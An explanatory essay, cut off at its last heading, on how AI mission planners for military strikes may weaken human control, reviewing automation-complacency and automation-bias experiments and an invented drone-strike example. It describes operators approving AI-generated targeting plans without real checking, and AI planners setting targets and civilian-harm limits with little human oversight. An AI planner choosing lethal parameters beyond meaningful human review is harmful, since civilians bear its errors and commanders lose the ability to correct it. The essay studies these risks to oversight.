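# How handing mission planning to AI can weaken human control of weapons, and what research on automation shows

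## From detailed orders to general goals: the argument in five steps

Military planning turns a purpose into instructions: what to attack, when, with which weapons, by what route, and under what circumstances to turn back. Officers and their staffs did this work themselves for most of the history of organised armies, but software now does part of it. An AI planner is software that turns a stated goal into a plan by choosing some or all of the mission parameters. These are the choices that define a military mission, such as the target, the route, the weapon and the amount of civilian harm a commander will accept. In 2023 the software company Palantir demonstrated a platform whose language model recommended missiles, long-range artillery or aircraft, depending on the situation. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) raised concerns about this development in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons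 Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*.

An operator can use such a planner and still set most of the parameters by hand. In goal-level tasking, the operator tells the system what to achieve and leaves it to work out how. Supporters value the speed. Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, and Mark Milley, formerly the most senior US military officer, want AI to do much of military planning, since it could test competing approaches thousands of times in simulation before anyone moves. Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* reports their proposal alongside a warning from Peter Burt, a researcher at the campaign group Drone Wars UK, that operators of a system with too many automated functions may be unable to monitor it properly or override it. Critics have developed that warning into a longer argument that as the planner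 sets more of the parameters, the people nominally in charge stop noticing its errors, lose track of events and become unable to step in.

Mission command is the practice of giving subordinates the purpose and limits of a task and leaving the method to them. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, trace it back some 150 years to the Prussian army and note that NATO has made it the alliance's overarching philosophy of command. In the Australian doctrine they draw on, orders follow the principle of "what not how". Defenders of goal-level tasking see it as an extension of this practice, in which a commander who sets sound limits keeps control. Much of the dispute is about who finds out the details. A captain who receives a goal from a colonel finds them out in the colonel's place, but if the colonel gives the same goal to software, perhaps no person does.

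### One strike, ordered in four ways

In an invented mission, enemy guns on the east bank of a river are shelling a town with ammunition from a warehouse on an industrial estate. A drone operator has to cut off the supply. Eight parameters define the strike, and as the order becomes more general, the operator sets fewer of them and the planner sets more.

| Parameter | Detailed order | Means left to the planner | Target left to the planner | Objective only |
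|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Operator: the northern of two warehouses | Operator | Planner | Planner |
| Area | Operator: the industrial estate | Operator | Operator: the whole district | Planner |
| Time window | Operator: Tuesday, 02:00 to 03:00 | Operator | Operator: the next four days | Planner |
| Route | Operator: up the river valley | Planner | Planner | Planner |
| Number of aircraft | Operator: two drones | Planner | Planner | Planner |
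| Weapon | Operator: one small guided bomb each | Planner | Planner | Planner |
| Acceptable civilian harm | Operator: no expected deaths or injuries | Operator | Operator | Planner |
| Abort conditions | Operator: people within 200 metres, or cloud over the roof | Operator | Operator | Planner |

To write the detailed order, the operator has to know which warehouse holds the shells and how good the evidence is. The operator also has to know who works or sleeps nearby and when they leave, what area enemy radar covers, how many drones are likely to get through, and what the bomb does to a brick wall at a given distance. Much of this comes from other people, such as intelligence analysts, lawyers and weather forecasters, but the operator has to ask them because the software only flies the aircraft.

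Once the planner chooses the means, the operator no longer needs to find out where the air defences are, how far the drones can fly on their fuel or which bomb suits the building. The operator still needs to understand the target and its surroundings. But the planner's choices also affect whether the attack stays within the operator's limit on civilian harm, because the bomb used influences how far fragments travel and the route determines where a damaged drone would fall.

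Leaving the target to the planner changes only one more row of the table, but that row matters most. The order is now to destroy ammunition stores in this district within four days, with no expected civilian casualties, and to turn back under the same conditions as before. To give this order responsibly, the operator must know the district in general (where its hospitals are, whether people are fleeing into it) and what the planner counts as an ammunition store. The operator no longer needs to find out what any particular building contains or who is next door. The order still limits civilian harm, but the limit now depends on the planner's estimate of who is present, and the operator has no independent estimate to check it against.

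In the last version, the operator gives only the objective of stopping shells from reaching the guns on the east bank. The operator must know why that objective is worth pursuing and whether the planner is generally dependable, but does not need to know that the warehouse exists. The planner might target the warehouse, a bridge, or the trucks on the road. It also sets the civilian-harm limit and the abort conditions, perhaps from standing rules that lawyers and engineers wrote months earlier for missions in general.

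Suppose that displaced families move into the southern warehouse two days before the strike. An operator writing the detailed order will study recent pictures of the estate to choose the hour, and so has a chance to notice the families' washing lines. An operator who has stated only an objective has no such chance unless the AI planner flags the change. It may well do so, since software can go through far more pictures than a person can, but the critics' argument concerns the cases where it doesn't.

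How much the planner chooses is separate from whether a person approves the plan before the drones launch. If the operator must approve it, the planner is a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses information and recommends targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. If the drones launch as soon as the plan is ready and the planner has picked the target, the planner and drones together are an autonomous weapon, meaning one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That wording follows a 2012 US directive, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time. If the operator picked the target, US policy would call the weapon semi-autonomous.

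Several of the eight parameters have counterparts in official policy. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires weapons with autonomous functions to complete their engagements within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or request further input from the operator. This requirement does not oblige the operator to name the target. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive, and US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense with concerns about any revision that would reduce human judgement over the use of force.

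### The five claims

The argument against goal-level tasking consists of five claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

1. People watch reliable automation less. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. The last part of the definition matters, because an operator who seldom checks a planner that seldom errs may simply be spending scarce time well. An experiment therefore has to compare people's checking with some standard of how much would be enough. The typical result of complacency is an omission error, a failure to act because the automation gave no warning. In the invented strike, the planner does not flag the families and the operator does not look. The claim would fail if people checked a system with a long clean record as closely as one that errs now and then.

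2. People shown a finished plan search less for a better one. Automation bias means relying on an automated system's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. It can lead to omission errors and also to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice from the automation. Inattention is not the trouble here. An operator may read the planner's proposal line by line and still never think of the rail siding five kilometres away, where the same shells pass and nobody lives. To test this, researchers can give some people a blank map and others a ready-made plan that is secretly poor, then count the alternatives each group examines and the number of people who settle for the poor plan.

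3. People who did not make the plan are slower to notice failure and take over, and their skills fade. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Planners build it up as they work, and supervisors may not. The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have in noticing a failure and taking over when they have been supervising a task and not doing it. The claim covers two very different spans of time. Slow recovery from a failure shows up within seconds or minutes, and a simulator can measure it. Loss of skill takes months or years, so the evidence has to come from working lives.

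4. Each success justifies handing over more, often without anyone deciding to. This is a claim about organisations. Suppose the planner's routes turn out well for six months. Operators stop changing them, a software update fills in the route by default, and the unit moves its route specialist to another job. Nobody has signed an order delegating the route, yet nobody is left who plans one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes a "gradual erosion of human decision-making" under pressure to match the speed of AI-driven warfare, with tools that militaries present as advisory creating pressure to delegate more. Simmons-Edler and colleagues added in their 2024 paper that going back to a lower level of autonomy is much harder once a system is in combat. No laboratory can settle this claim. The evidence has to come from the histories of particular weapons: who permitted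 what, and when.

5. These effects carry over to lethal decisions in combat. Most research on automation comes from other work, and the difference could cut either way. Someone who knows that a mistake will kill may check more carefully than a volunteer in a simulator, while fear, fatigue and a short deadline may have the opposite effect. Soldiers might also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it deserves to be followed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with future US officers and members of the public, starts from the observation that behavioural research on automation bias in military settings is limited.

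The five steps do not all depend on one another. People may monitor poorly, search too narrowly or take over too slowly, and evidence against one of these failures does not weaken the case for the others. If organisations do not drift towards more delegation, however, a military that understood these problems could choose a degree of delegation and keep to it. And if the effects do not carry over to lethal decisions, much good research on pilots and students has little bearing on weapons.

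### Errors, control and responsibility

People on both sides of this dispute often confuse three questions: whether AI planning leads to fewer mistakes, whether people control what happens, and who is responsible for it. Answering one doesn't settle the others. An operator with full control, who sets all eight parameters and watches the drones the whole way, may still hit the wrong warehouse. A planner given only an objective may repeatedly hit the right building even though people have very little control over it, because nobody at headquarters could explain its choices or stop it in time.

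Responsibility is different because institutions can assign it by rule. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official places responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This holds whether the operator spent two hours or two seconds on the plan. Some legal scholars doubt that such rules are enough and write of responsibility gaps. As Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) summarise the concern in *Beyond Killer Robots*, when harm results from an opaque mix of human and machine actions, it may be hard to identify anyone who can fairly be held accountable.

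"Meaningful human control", the best-known phrase in the debate, combines two of these questions. It is the disputed standard that people must understand and influence a weapon's use enough to be responsible for it. Jungherr and colleagues break it into four abilities: to understand what the system is doing, to monitor it in real time, to step in when something goes wrong, and to answer for the outcome. The first three describe control, but the fourth depends partly on law, and an army can meet it on paper with an operator who has none of the other three.

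Governments do not agree even on the word "control". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) separates control by design, which engineers and commanders exercise before a weapon is in use, from direct control, a person's ability to end an engagement under way. It explains that US policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" because American officials find the idea of control misleading and too restrictive. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

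The five claims are about control, mainly direct control. AI-assisted crews could stop checking and still kill fewer bystanders, so evidence about bystander deaths is not enough to settle whether crews are checking, or the reverse.

### From process plants to weapons

The worry is much older than AI planners. Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process industries in *Ironies of Automation*, with examples from aircraft flight decks. She argued that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator must watch the automation and take over when it fails.

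People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Vigilance studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms help, but someone then has to notice when the alarm system itself has failed, and operators do not effectively monitor automation that has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers sometimes required operators to keep a log to stay alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

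Checking a computer's decisions is also difficult because the computer works faster than the operator and takes more factors into account. The operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Yet the usual reason for installing the computer is that human judgement was not good enough for the job. Bainbridge called such checking "an impossible task". People who follow a computer's advice also react more slowly than people who generate the actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking the problem through.

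A person who suddenly has to take over from an automated system must act on very little information. By contrast, operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The person taking over may also be out of practice. A formerly skilled operator who has spent years monitoring may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target, when something is already wrong and more than ordinary skill is needed. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of the time relied on skills their supervisors had learned under manual control, which later generations would not have. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, might therefore need the most spending on training.

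Bainbridge did not oppose automation, and some of the studies in the paper found benefits from it. In one, manual control was better for a single simple task, but an autopilot was better in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot left them free to think. Operators also do not always rely on automation. At one automated plant, managers had to stay through the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

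The material for the claims about watching and taking over thus already existed in 1983, along with much of the material for the claim about searching. It did not cover weapons or the drift of organisations towards more delegation. Research over the following decades made the terms more precise. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments on both problems, which researchers had typically treated separately, and proposed a single explanation based on attention.

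Writers on military AI took up this theme as militaries began using planning and targeting software. A system that needs a person's approval is usually called "human-in-the-loop". In 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues warned that this term, which had suggested hands-on remote control, was beginning to cover automated targeting in which a person presses a "go" button with minimal insight into what the weapon is doing or why. They also expected commanders to rely on analysis and suggestions that they could not easily double-check.

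In a second paper, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, an overlapping group (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) made this point central to their case. They list "erosion of human oversight" among the risks of AI-powered weapons, along with unexpected escalation and poor reliability in unfamiliar environments. One of their examples is a commander who defers to faulty planning advice from an AI. They write that people who are formally in the loop often defer to flawed recommendations, especially under time pressure or when it is unclear who has the authority to intervene. They would therefore apply stricter oversight to any system in which machine learning contributes to a decision about lethal force, or to advice on one, whether or not a human approves the result. That rule would cover an AI planner that only recommends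 a strike.

The 2025 paper argues for a policy and reports no experiment of its own. Jungherr and colleagues repeat the warning that automation can dull people's awareness and make it harder for them to step in, but they don't test it either. Their own data come from a survey of what 9,000 people in nine countries think of military AI, and for the warning they cite three works on automation published between 1995 and 1999.

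## Simulated cockpits: how reliable automation goes unwatched

Bainbridge warned that operators stop monitoring dependable automation. Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) offered the first experimental evidence that people miss failures as a result. Forty people flew a simple simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The automation detected only some of the malfunctions, and the participants had to notice the rest.

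The researchers varied the share of malfunctions that the automation caught. For some participants the share stayed high or stayed low throughout, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation kept changing. But when participants only had to watch the systems, they were very good at noticing failures, and changes in reliability made no difference.

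Both results narrow the claim that people watch reliable automation less. Some of the participants with constant automation had a system that was consistently poor, so they seem to have become less watchful because its performance was steady, not because it rarely failed. An AI planner that goes wrong at the same modest rate every week might have the same effect. Participants could also watch well when they had nothing else to do, at least for half an hour, which is about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could keep it up. They had trouble when they had other work. An operator who only checks plans is therefore better placed than one who must also answer the radio and follow three aircraft on a map.

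### The same events with and without an aid

Parasuraman and colleagues compared one kind of automation with another. To find out what people notice without automation, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues ran an experiment, published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) described it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

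Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also pressed one button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map and another button when a gauge drifted into its red zone. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds, so a distracted student could miss the event. There were 100 such events in all.

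Half of the students also had a monitoring aid, which announced events on the screen and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid gave no message for six events, and for six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
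|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 6 events the aid failed to announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses, of 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Missing an event is an omission error, and following a wrong instruction is a commission error. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, while nearly a quarter followed all of them.

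Yet the students with the aid did better overall. They handled about 11 more ordinary events correctly, and about six fewer of the 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong. A manager who looked only at the total score would install the aid, and would miss that the share of unannounced events people noticed fell from 97% to 59%.

The aid announced 94 events in 100, so some relaxation was reasonable. But students without it, who had the same joystick task, noticed nearly all of the six events it didn't announce, which gives a rough benchmark. The students with the aid steered no better and found the work just as difficult, so they don't seem to have used the attention they saved for anything more useful. Since checking an instruction took only a glance at another part of the screen, it is hard to see missing those events as a sensible way to save effort.

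On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, well below the true figure. People can apparently believe that a machine fails one time in five and still not look for the failures. An army may therefore not solve the problem by telling operators that the software makes mistakes, since these students already knew that about the aid. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring tended to make more errors of both kinds.

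### Professional pilots

Students taking part for course credit have little at stake and no professional habits to rely on. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues therefore tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials. The pilots could make both omission and commission errors during simulated flights. Making some of them more accountable for their performance had no significant effect.

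Mosier and colleagues later found, however, that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other information and less likely to make errors. Because the researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. Pilots who were already careful may also have been more likely to feel accountable. Still, the two results together suggest that a rule holding operators responsible for what a military AI tool does may not make them check it.

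Aviation Today described a test in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alerting system falsely reported a fire, virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine anyway. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

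Memory is also an unreliable guide to what happened. The pilots Mosier and colleagues studied tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A drone operator who approves a bad strike might likewise sincerely report having seen confirmation in the imagery. An inquiry that relied on this account would then conclude that the checking had worked and the evidence had been misleading.

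### Where the attention goes

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* offers an explanation based on attention that fits the 1993 experiment well. A person with several tasks has to divide limited attention between them. Steering goes wrong within seconds if ignored, but the automated task usually goes well even when nobody watches it, so each time the person checks it and finds nothing wrong, they have slightly less reason to check again. When the automated task is the only one, nothing draws attention away from it, and the problem disappears.

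This also helps to explain why experts become complacent too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency in both novices and experts, and finds that simple practice does not overcome it. Expertise helps a pilot interpret a gauge only if the pilot looks at it. When automation mostly works, people practicing with it usually find nothing wrong when they check, so practice may teach them that checking is a waste of time.

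Skitka's own explanations were more social. Aviation Today lists several: people take mental shortcuts, make less effort when they share a job, feel less responsible for it, and tend to treat the computer as an authority. These are compatible with the attention account, since each would give someone a reason to look elsewhere, but they suggest different remedies. If the main problem is workload, a commander should give the supervisor fewer tasks. If it is shared responsibility, a supervisor with plenty of time may still not check.

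In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system to record what people check when a computer aid diagnoses a fault. The readings needed to verify the diagnosis stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and then appear for ten seconds. Most diagnoses take two to four readings to verify. The researchers can therefore tell whether someone checked fully, partly or not at all, and whether that person went on to accept a wrong diagnosis.

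In earlier studies with this type of task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked all the necessary information, and only a minority of those who did check it all made the error. From their own experiments, Manzey and colleagues concluded that commission errors could happen in three ways: people check too little, they find the contradictory evidence but discount it, or they bring up the right reading but fail to take it in, which the researchers compare to looking without seeing.

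These errors call for different remedies. Making the evidence easier to reach should help people who check too little, but not people who see it and still follow the computer. Operators who look at the evidence without taking it in pose the biggest problem for oversight, because a log would record that they had opened the right image before approving the strike.

### Does handing over more make it worse?

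The case against goal-level tasking implies that checking declines as the planner takes over more of the choices, but the evidence for this is mixed. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots whose aircraft were icing up. One aid showed the pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do about it. When the information was accurate, pilots made more correct decisions with either aid than with none. When it was inaccurate, they did worse with either aid than with none, and the aid that also gave recommendations did more harm.

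Manzey and colleagues expected to find the same pattern in the space capsule. They gave 56 engineering students either no aid or one of three kinds. The simplest diagnosed the fault, a more advanced one also listed the necessary actions, and the most advanced carried out those actions once the participant agreed. The aids improved performance and reduced workload. Complacency and automation bias also appeared, but they did not depend on how much the aid did. The most automated aid caused trouble when people had to return to manual control, but that is a separate problem. In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, which used a similar task, people checked more carefully when the aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it. However, they had a fixed interval for the veto, so time pressure may explain some of the difference.

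Giving people an aid probably makes them check less. It is much less certain that each further step of delegation reduces checking again. Leaving a drone's route to the planner may cause most of the drop in an operator's vigilance, and leaving the weapon to it as well may add little. Or vigilance may decline steadily with each step. The aids in these experiments dealt with one fault at a time, and a planner that chooses targets is a different kind of aid.

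An AI mission planner's work is also harder to check. Skitka's students had an infallible gauge a few centimetres away. An operator who wants to verify a planner's estimate of how many people are inside a warehouse may need hours of surveillance video or a telephone call to someone nearby. Manzey and colleagues expected people to check less when verification took more effort. If they are right, the cockpit experiments may understate the problem for military planning, though higher stakes could make operators check more.

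Policy researchers already apply these ideas to AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes harm from overreliance on AI and autonomous systems, ranging from false legal accusations to deaths, and singles out military operations as an area of concern. *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated task in which an imperfect aid helps people keep drones from colliding, and examines how the aid's tendency towards one kind of error affects trust and dependence. Operators may likewise learn to ignore an AI planner's warnings if it often raises false alarms, or to assume that all is well if it stays silent.

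### A second person, an order to verify, and a warning

Skitka tested two obvious remedies, adding a second person and ordering people to check, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs on the same simulated flights. In the pairs, the co-pilot helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems as a stand-in for other duties. The experimenters told some participants that they could verify the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and told a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

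Adding a second person made no detectable difference to either kind of error, and neither did the word on the screen. People ordered to verify followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among people told only that they could verify, but the gap was too small to rule out chance. Teaching people about the errors lowered their average to 2.59, though they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. The published version, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports the same pattern.

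The experiment compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone, so it could have missed a modest benefit from having a partner. Even so, it gives little reassurance to a military that relies on a second signature for each strike, because the second officer may assume that the first has checked, and both may assume that the computer has. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* argues that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is right, but reducing commission errors by about a third is still worthwhile. The difference between the two kinds of error may arise because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to doubt, whereas nothing prompts doubt when the aid is silent.

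In the earlier space-capsule studies, people who had never seen the aid fail in training were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. Manzey and colleagues then found that a failure had a stronger effect than a run of good performance. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures better when the automation's reliability changed. Together, these findings suggest that a unit could keep its operators alert by mixing deliberately faulty plans into their training. It would have to keep doing so, since people's reliance on an aid continues to change with experience.

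### Is "complacency" an explanation?

Some researchers object to the concept of complacency itself. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific one. They argued that it swaps one label for another without breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. For example, if an accident investigator writes that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, but the only sign of complacency is the missed warning, the report hasn't explained why they missed it. Dekker's *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015) made the same charge of circularity against the attention model from the 2010 review.

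The objection has some force against the 1993 experiment, where researchers inferred complacency from the fact that people detected fewer failures. It has less force against the later work. Skitka counted button presses on identical events, and the gap between 41% and 3% remains whether or not anyone calls it complacency. In the space-capsule task, researchers record checking separately from mistakes, so they could have found that people who accepted wrong diagnoses had checked as thoroughly as everyone else, but most of those people had checked less. Manzey and colleagues also predicted that complacency would rise with the degree of automation, and it didn't, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no evidence could count against the concept. Defenders of related concepts, such as situation awareness and trust in automation, have similarly pointed to many experiments and established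 measures.

Dekker and Hollnagel recommended that researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to how people perform, and the better experiments do this. An army that followed the same advice would measure how often its operators open the evidence before approving a plan and how many planted errors they catch. It would not need to decide whether they were complacent, a word that tends to make a problem of workload and design look like a fault of character.

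The warning about overgeneralising is harder to answer, because eight-minute trials with students do not show how a targeting officer behaves after three weeks of war. The critics Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue more recently, in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, that their field treats human variability as a defect, although systems work largely because people make up for what designers failed to foresee. In one study they describe, anaesthetic teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before each operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They also discuss the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which software pushed the nose down. The manufacturer had not told pilots that the software existed, so it would be absurd to blame them for failing to watch it.

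The cockpit experiments measure only whether people catch errors the experimenters planted. They don't measure how often a supervisor improves a sound plan or spots a danger that nobody thought to include. If operators stop looking closely at plans, they will presumably do less of both, so the omission rate may understate the loss.

### Fewer errors, weaker checking: an invented calculation

Skitka's results are easy to misread because they combine a better total score with worse detection of the aid's failures. At a headquarters that uses an AI planner, the number of faulty plans that get through is the number of plans multiplied by the share that are faulty and by the share of faulty plans that the supervisor misses.

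| | Older planner | Newer planner | Newer planner, ten times the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Faulty plans | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Supervisor catches | 40 (80%) | 3 (30%) | 30 (30%) |
| Faulty plans that get through | 10 | 7 | 70 |

Fewer faulty plans per thousand get through with the newer planner because it produces fewer of them. The supervisor catches a much smaller share than before and now contributes very little, but someone who looks only at the results will conclude that oversight has improved. Without a supervisor, ten faulty plans per thousand would get through with the newer planner, the same number as with the older planner and a careful person checking it.

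The last column shows what happens if the headquarters uses the planner's speed to produce more plans. The error rate stays at seven in a thousand, but 70 faulty plans get through, up from ten. Most of the increase comes from producing ten times as many plans, since the older planner and its careful supervisor would have let 100 through at that volume. But the total matters more than the rate to people living near the targets, and a supervisor who still caught 80% of the new planner's faulty plans would have let only 20 through.

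Weak checking does the most harm when the planner gets worse. Suppose the enemy learns to deceive the newer planner, and its error rate rises to the older planner's 50 faulty plans in every thousand. A supervisor who still catches only 30% of them will miss 35, compared with ten when the older planner was in use. Failures might make the supervisor more careful, but only after someone notices one. If each faulty plan has a 30% chance of being caught, an average of between two and three will get through before the first catch.

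## Flight-planning and missile-planning aids: accepting the plan on the screen

The cockpit experiments involved no planning, so they offer little evidence about how people search for a better plan, which is a different task from checking the one on the screen. The studies closest to AI mission planning date from the 1990s and 2000s. Researchers gave people software that proposed flight routes or matched weapons to targets, and deliberately made some of the proposals bad.

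### Three tools for avoiding a storm

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying to replan flights that were heading into bad weather. Their software showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map, and it calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes for any route. Ten pilots used each of three versions, which gave access to the same weather data and differed only in how routes were created.

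One group had to draw their routes, clicking from one navigation point to the next while the computer calculated the consequences. A second group could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The third group had both tools, but as soon as the computer detected a problem with the original plan, it also displayed an alternative without being asked. According to the forecast, this route avoided all turbulence and rain.

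On the first flight, from Portland to the Chicago area, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way, and all 30 pilots went north of it. Nine of the ten pilots who could ask the computer for a route took the one it suggested, and so did nine of the ten who were given it without asking. Of the ten pilots who drew their own routes, only two chose the same path, which passed fairly close to the storm, while six stayed farther away.

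The pilots talked through their reasoning as they worked, so Layton and colleagues could see where the difference came from. A pilot drawing a route leg by leg had to choose whether to turn towards the destination or continue past the storm. To decide, he zoomed in, saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm, and began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 pilots with access to the computer's routes, 18 looked at the suggestion on a map of the whole country and concluded that it seemed fine.

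Both routes were reasonable, so nobody made a mistake on this flight. Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow a label for what they saw. Their step-by-step account of the pilots' zooming, seeing and doubting is the kind of explanation that Dekker and Hollnagel later demanded. The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they did not foresee it happening on this flight.

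### A gap between two thunderstorms

The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, tested whether pilots would reject bad advice. Thunderstorms were scattered across the route, some too tall for the aircraft to fly over. The software treated the forecast as certain, so it proposed flying through a gap between two severe storms to the east. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two might have merged. A route to the west was better, and the computer would suggest one if a pilot told it to allow light turbulence and rain.

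| Pilots, out of 10 in each group | Drew their own routes | Could ask for a route | Received a route unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared different directions in detail: Portland to Chicago area | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same: Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| The same: Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| The same: Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Chose the poor eastern route to San Antonio | 1 | 3 | 4 |

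Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote in a longer report on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but the counts were only four pilots and one. If the tools made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur by chance about three times in ten. The differences on the Portland flight have much stronger statistical support, but no bad plan was offered on that flight.

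*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and revise flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) considered the dispatchers and pilots together and concluded that a computer's suggestion can change how people assess a situation and compare options if it arrives early in their thinking. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them towards a poor decision. Results from 57 people in two professions are stronger evidence than results from the pilots alone, with ten in each group, but everyone used the same software.

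The first two flights in the table fit the claim that people shown a finished plan search less for a better one, but the third does not. On that flight, nine of the ten pilots who received the eastern route without asking for it worked out a route in another direction, more than in either of the other groups. All the pilots flew the cases in the same order, so they may have grown warier of the tool by then. Four of the ten still accepted the poor route.

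Several pilots in this group considered the western route but ruled it out because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes late in the flight. They saw no other plausible option and returned to the computer's route without considering how the storms on either side of it might develop. A pilot from another group kept his own western route despite moderate turbulence by raising the altitude of the affected leg. One pilot who accepted the computer's suggestion later told the researchers that he preferred the western route.

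A proposed plan can therefore skew people's judgment even when they look at alternatives. It becomes the default, and a single drawback is enough to rule out an alternative, while the default stands unless someone looks for its faults. In the invented strike, an operator might consider hitting the shells at the rail siding instead, learn that cloud often covers it, and return to the warehouse the planner proposed without asking who sleeps there. The records would still show that the operator had considered two targets. Counting the alternatives people examine is therefore not a sufficient test of the claim, and researchers also need to know whether people examine the proposal as critically as the alternatives.

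People can make the same error without a computer's suggestion. The one pilot who drew his own route into the eastern gap chose each leg by picking the next point that was farther from the nearest storm, and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He too said later that the western route was clearly better. People have long used the shortcut of eliminating options on a single criterion, and a computer's proposal affects which option remains.

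### Aids that inform and aids that recommend

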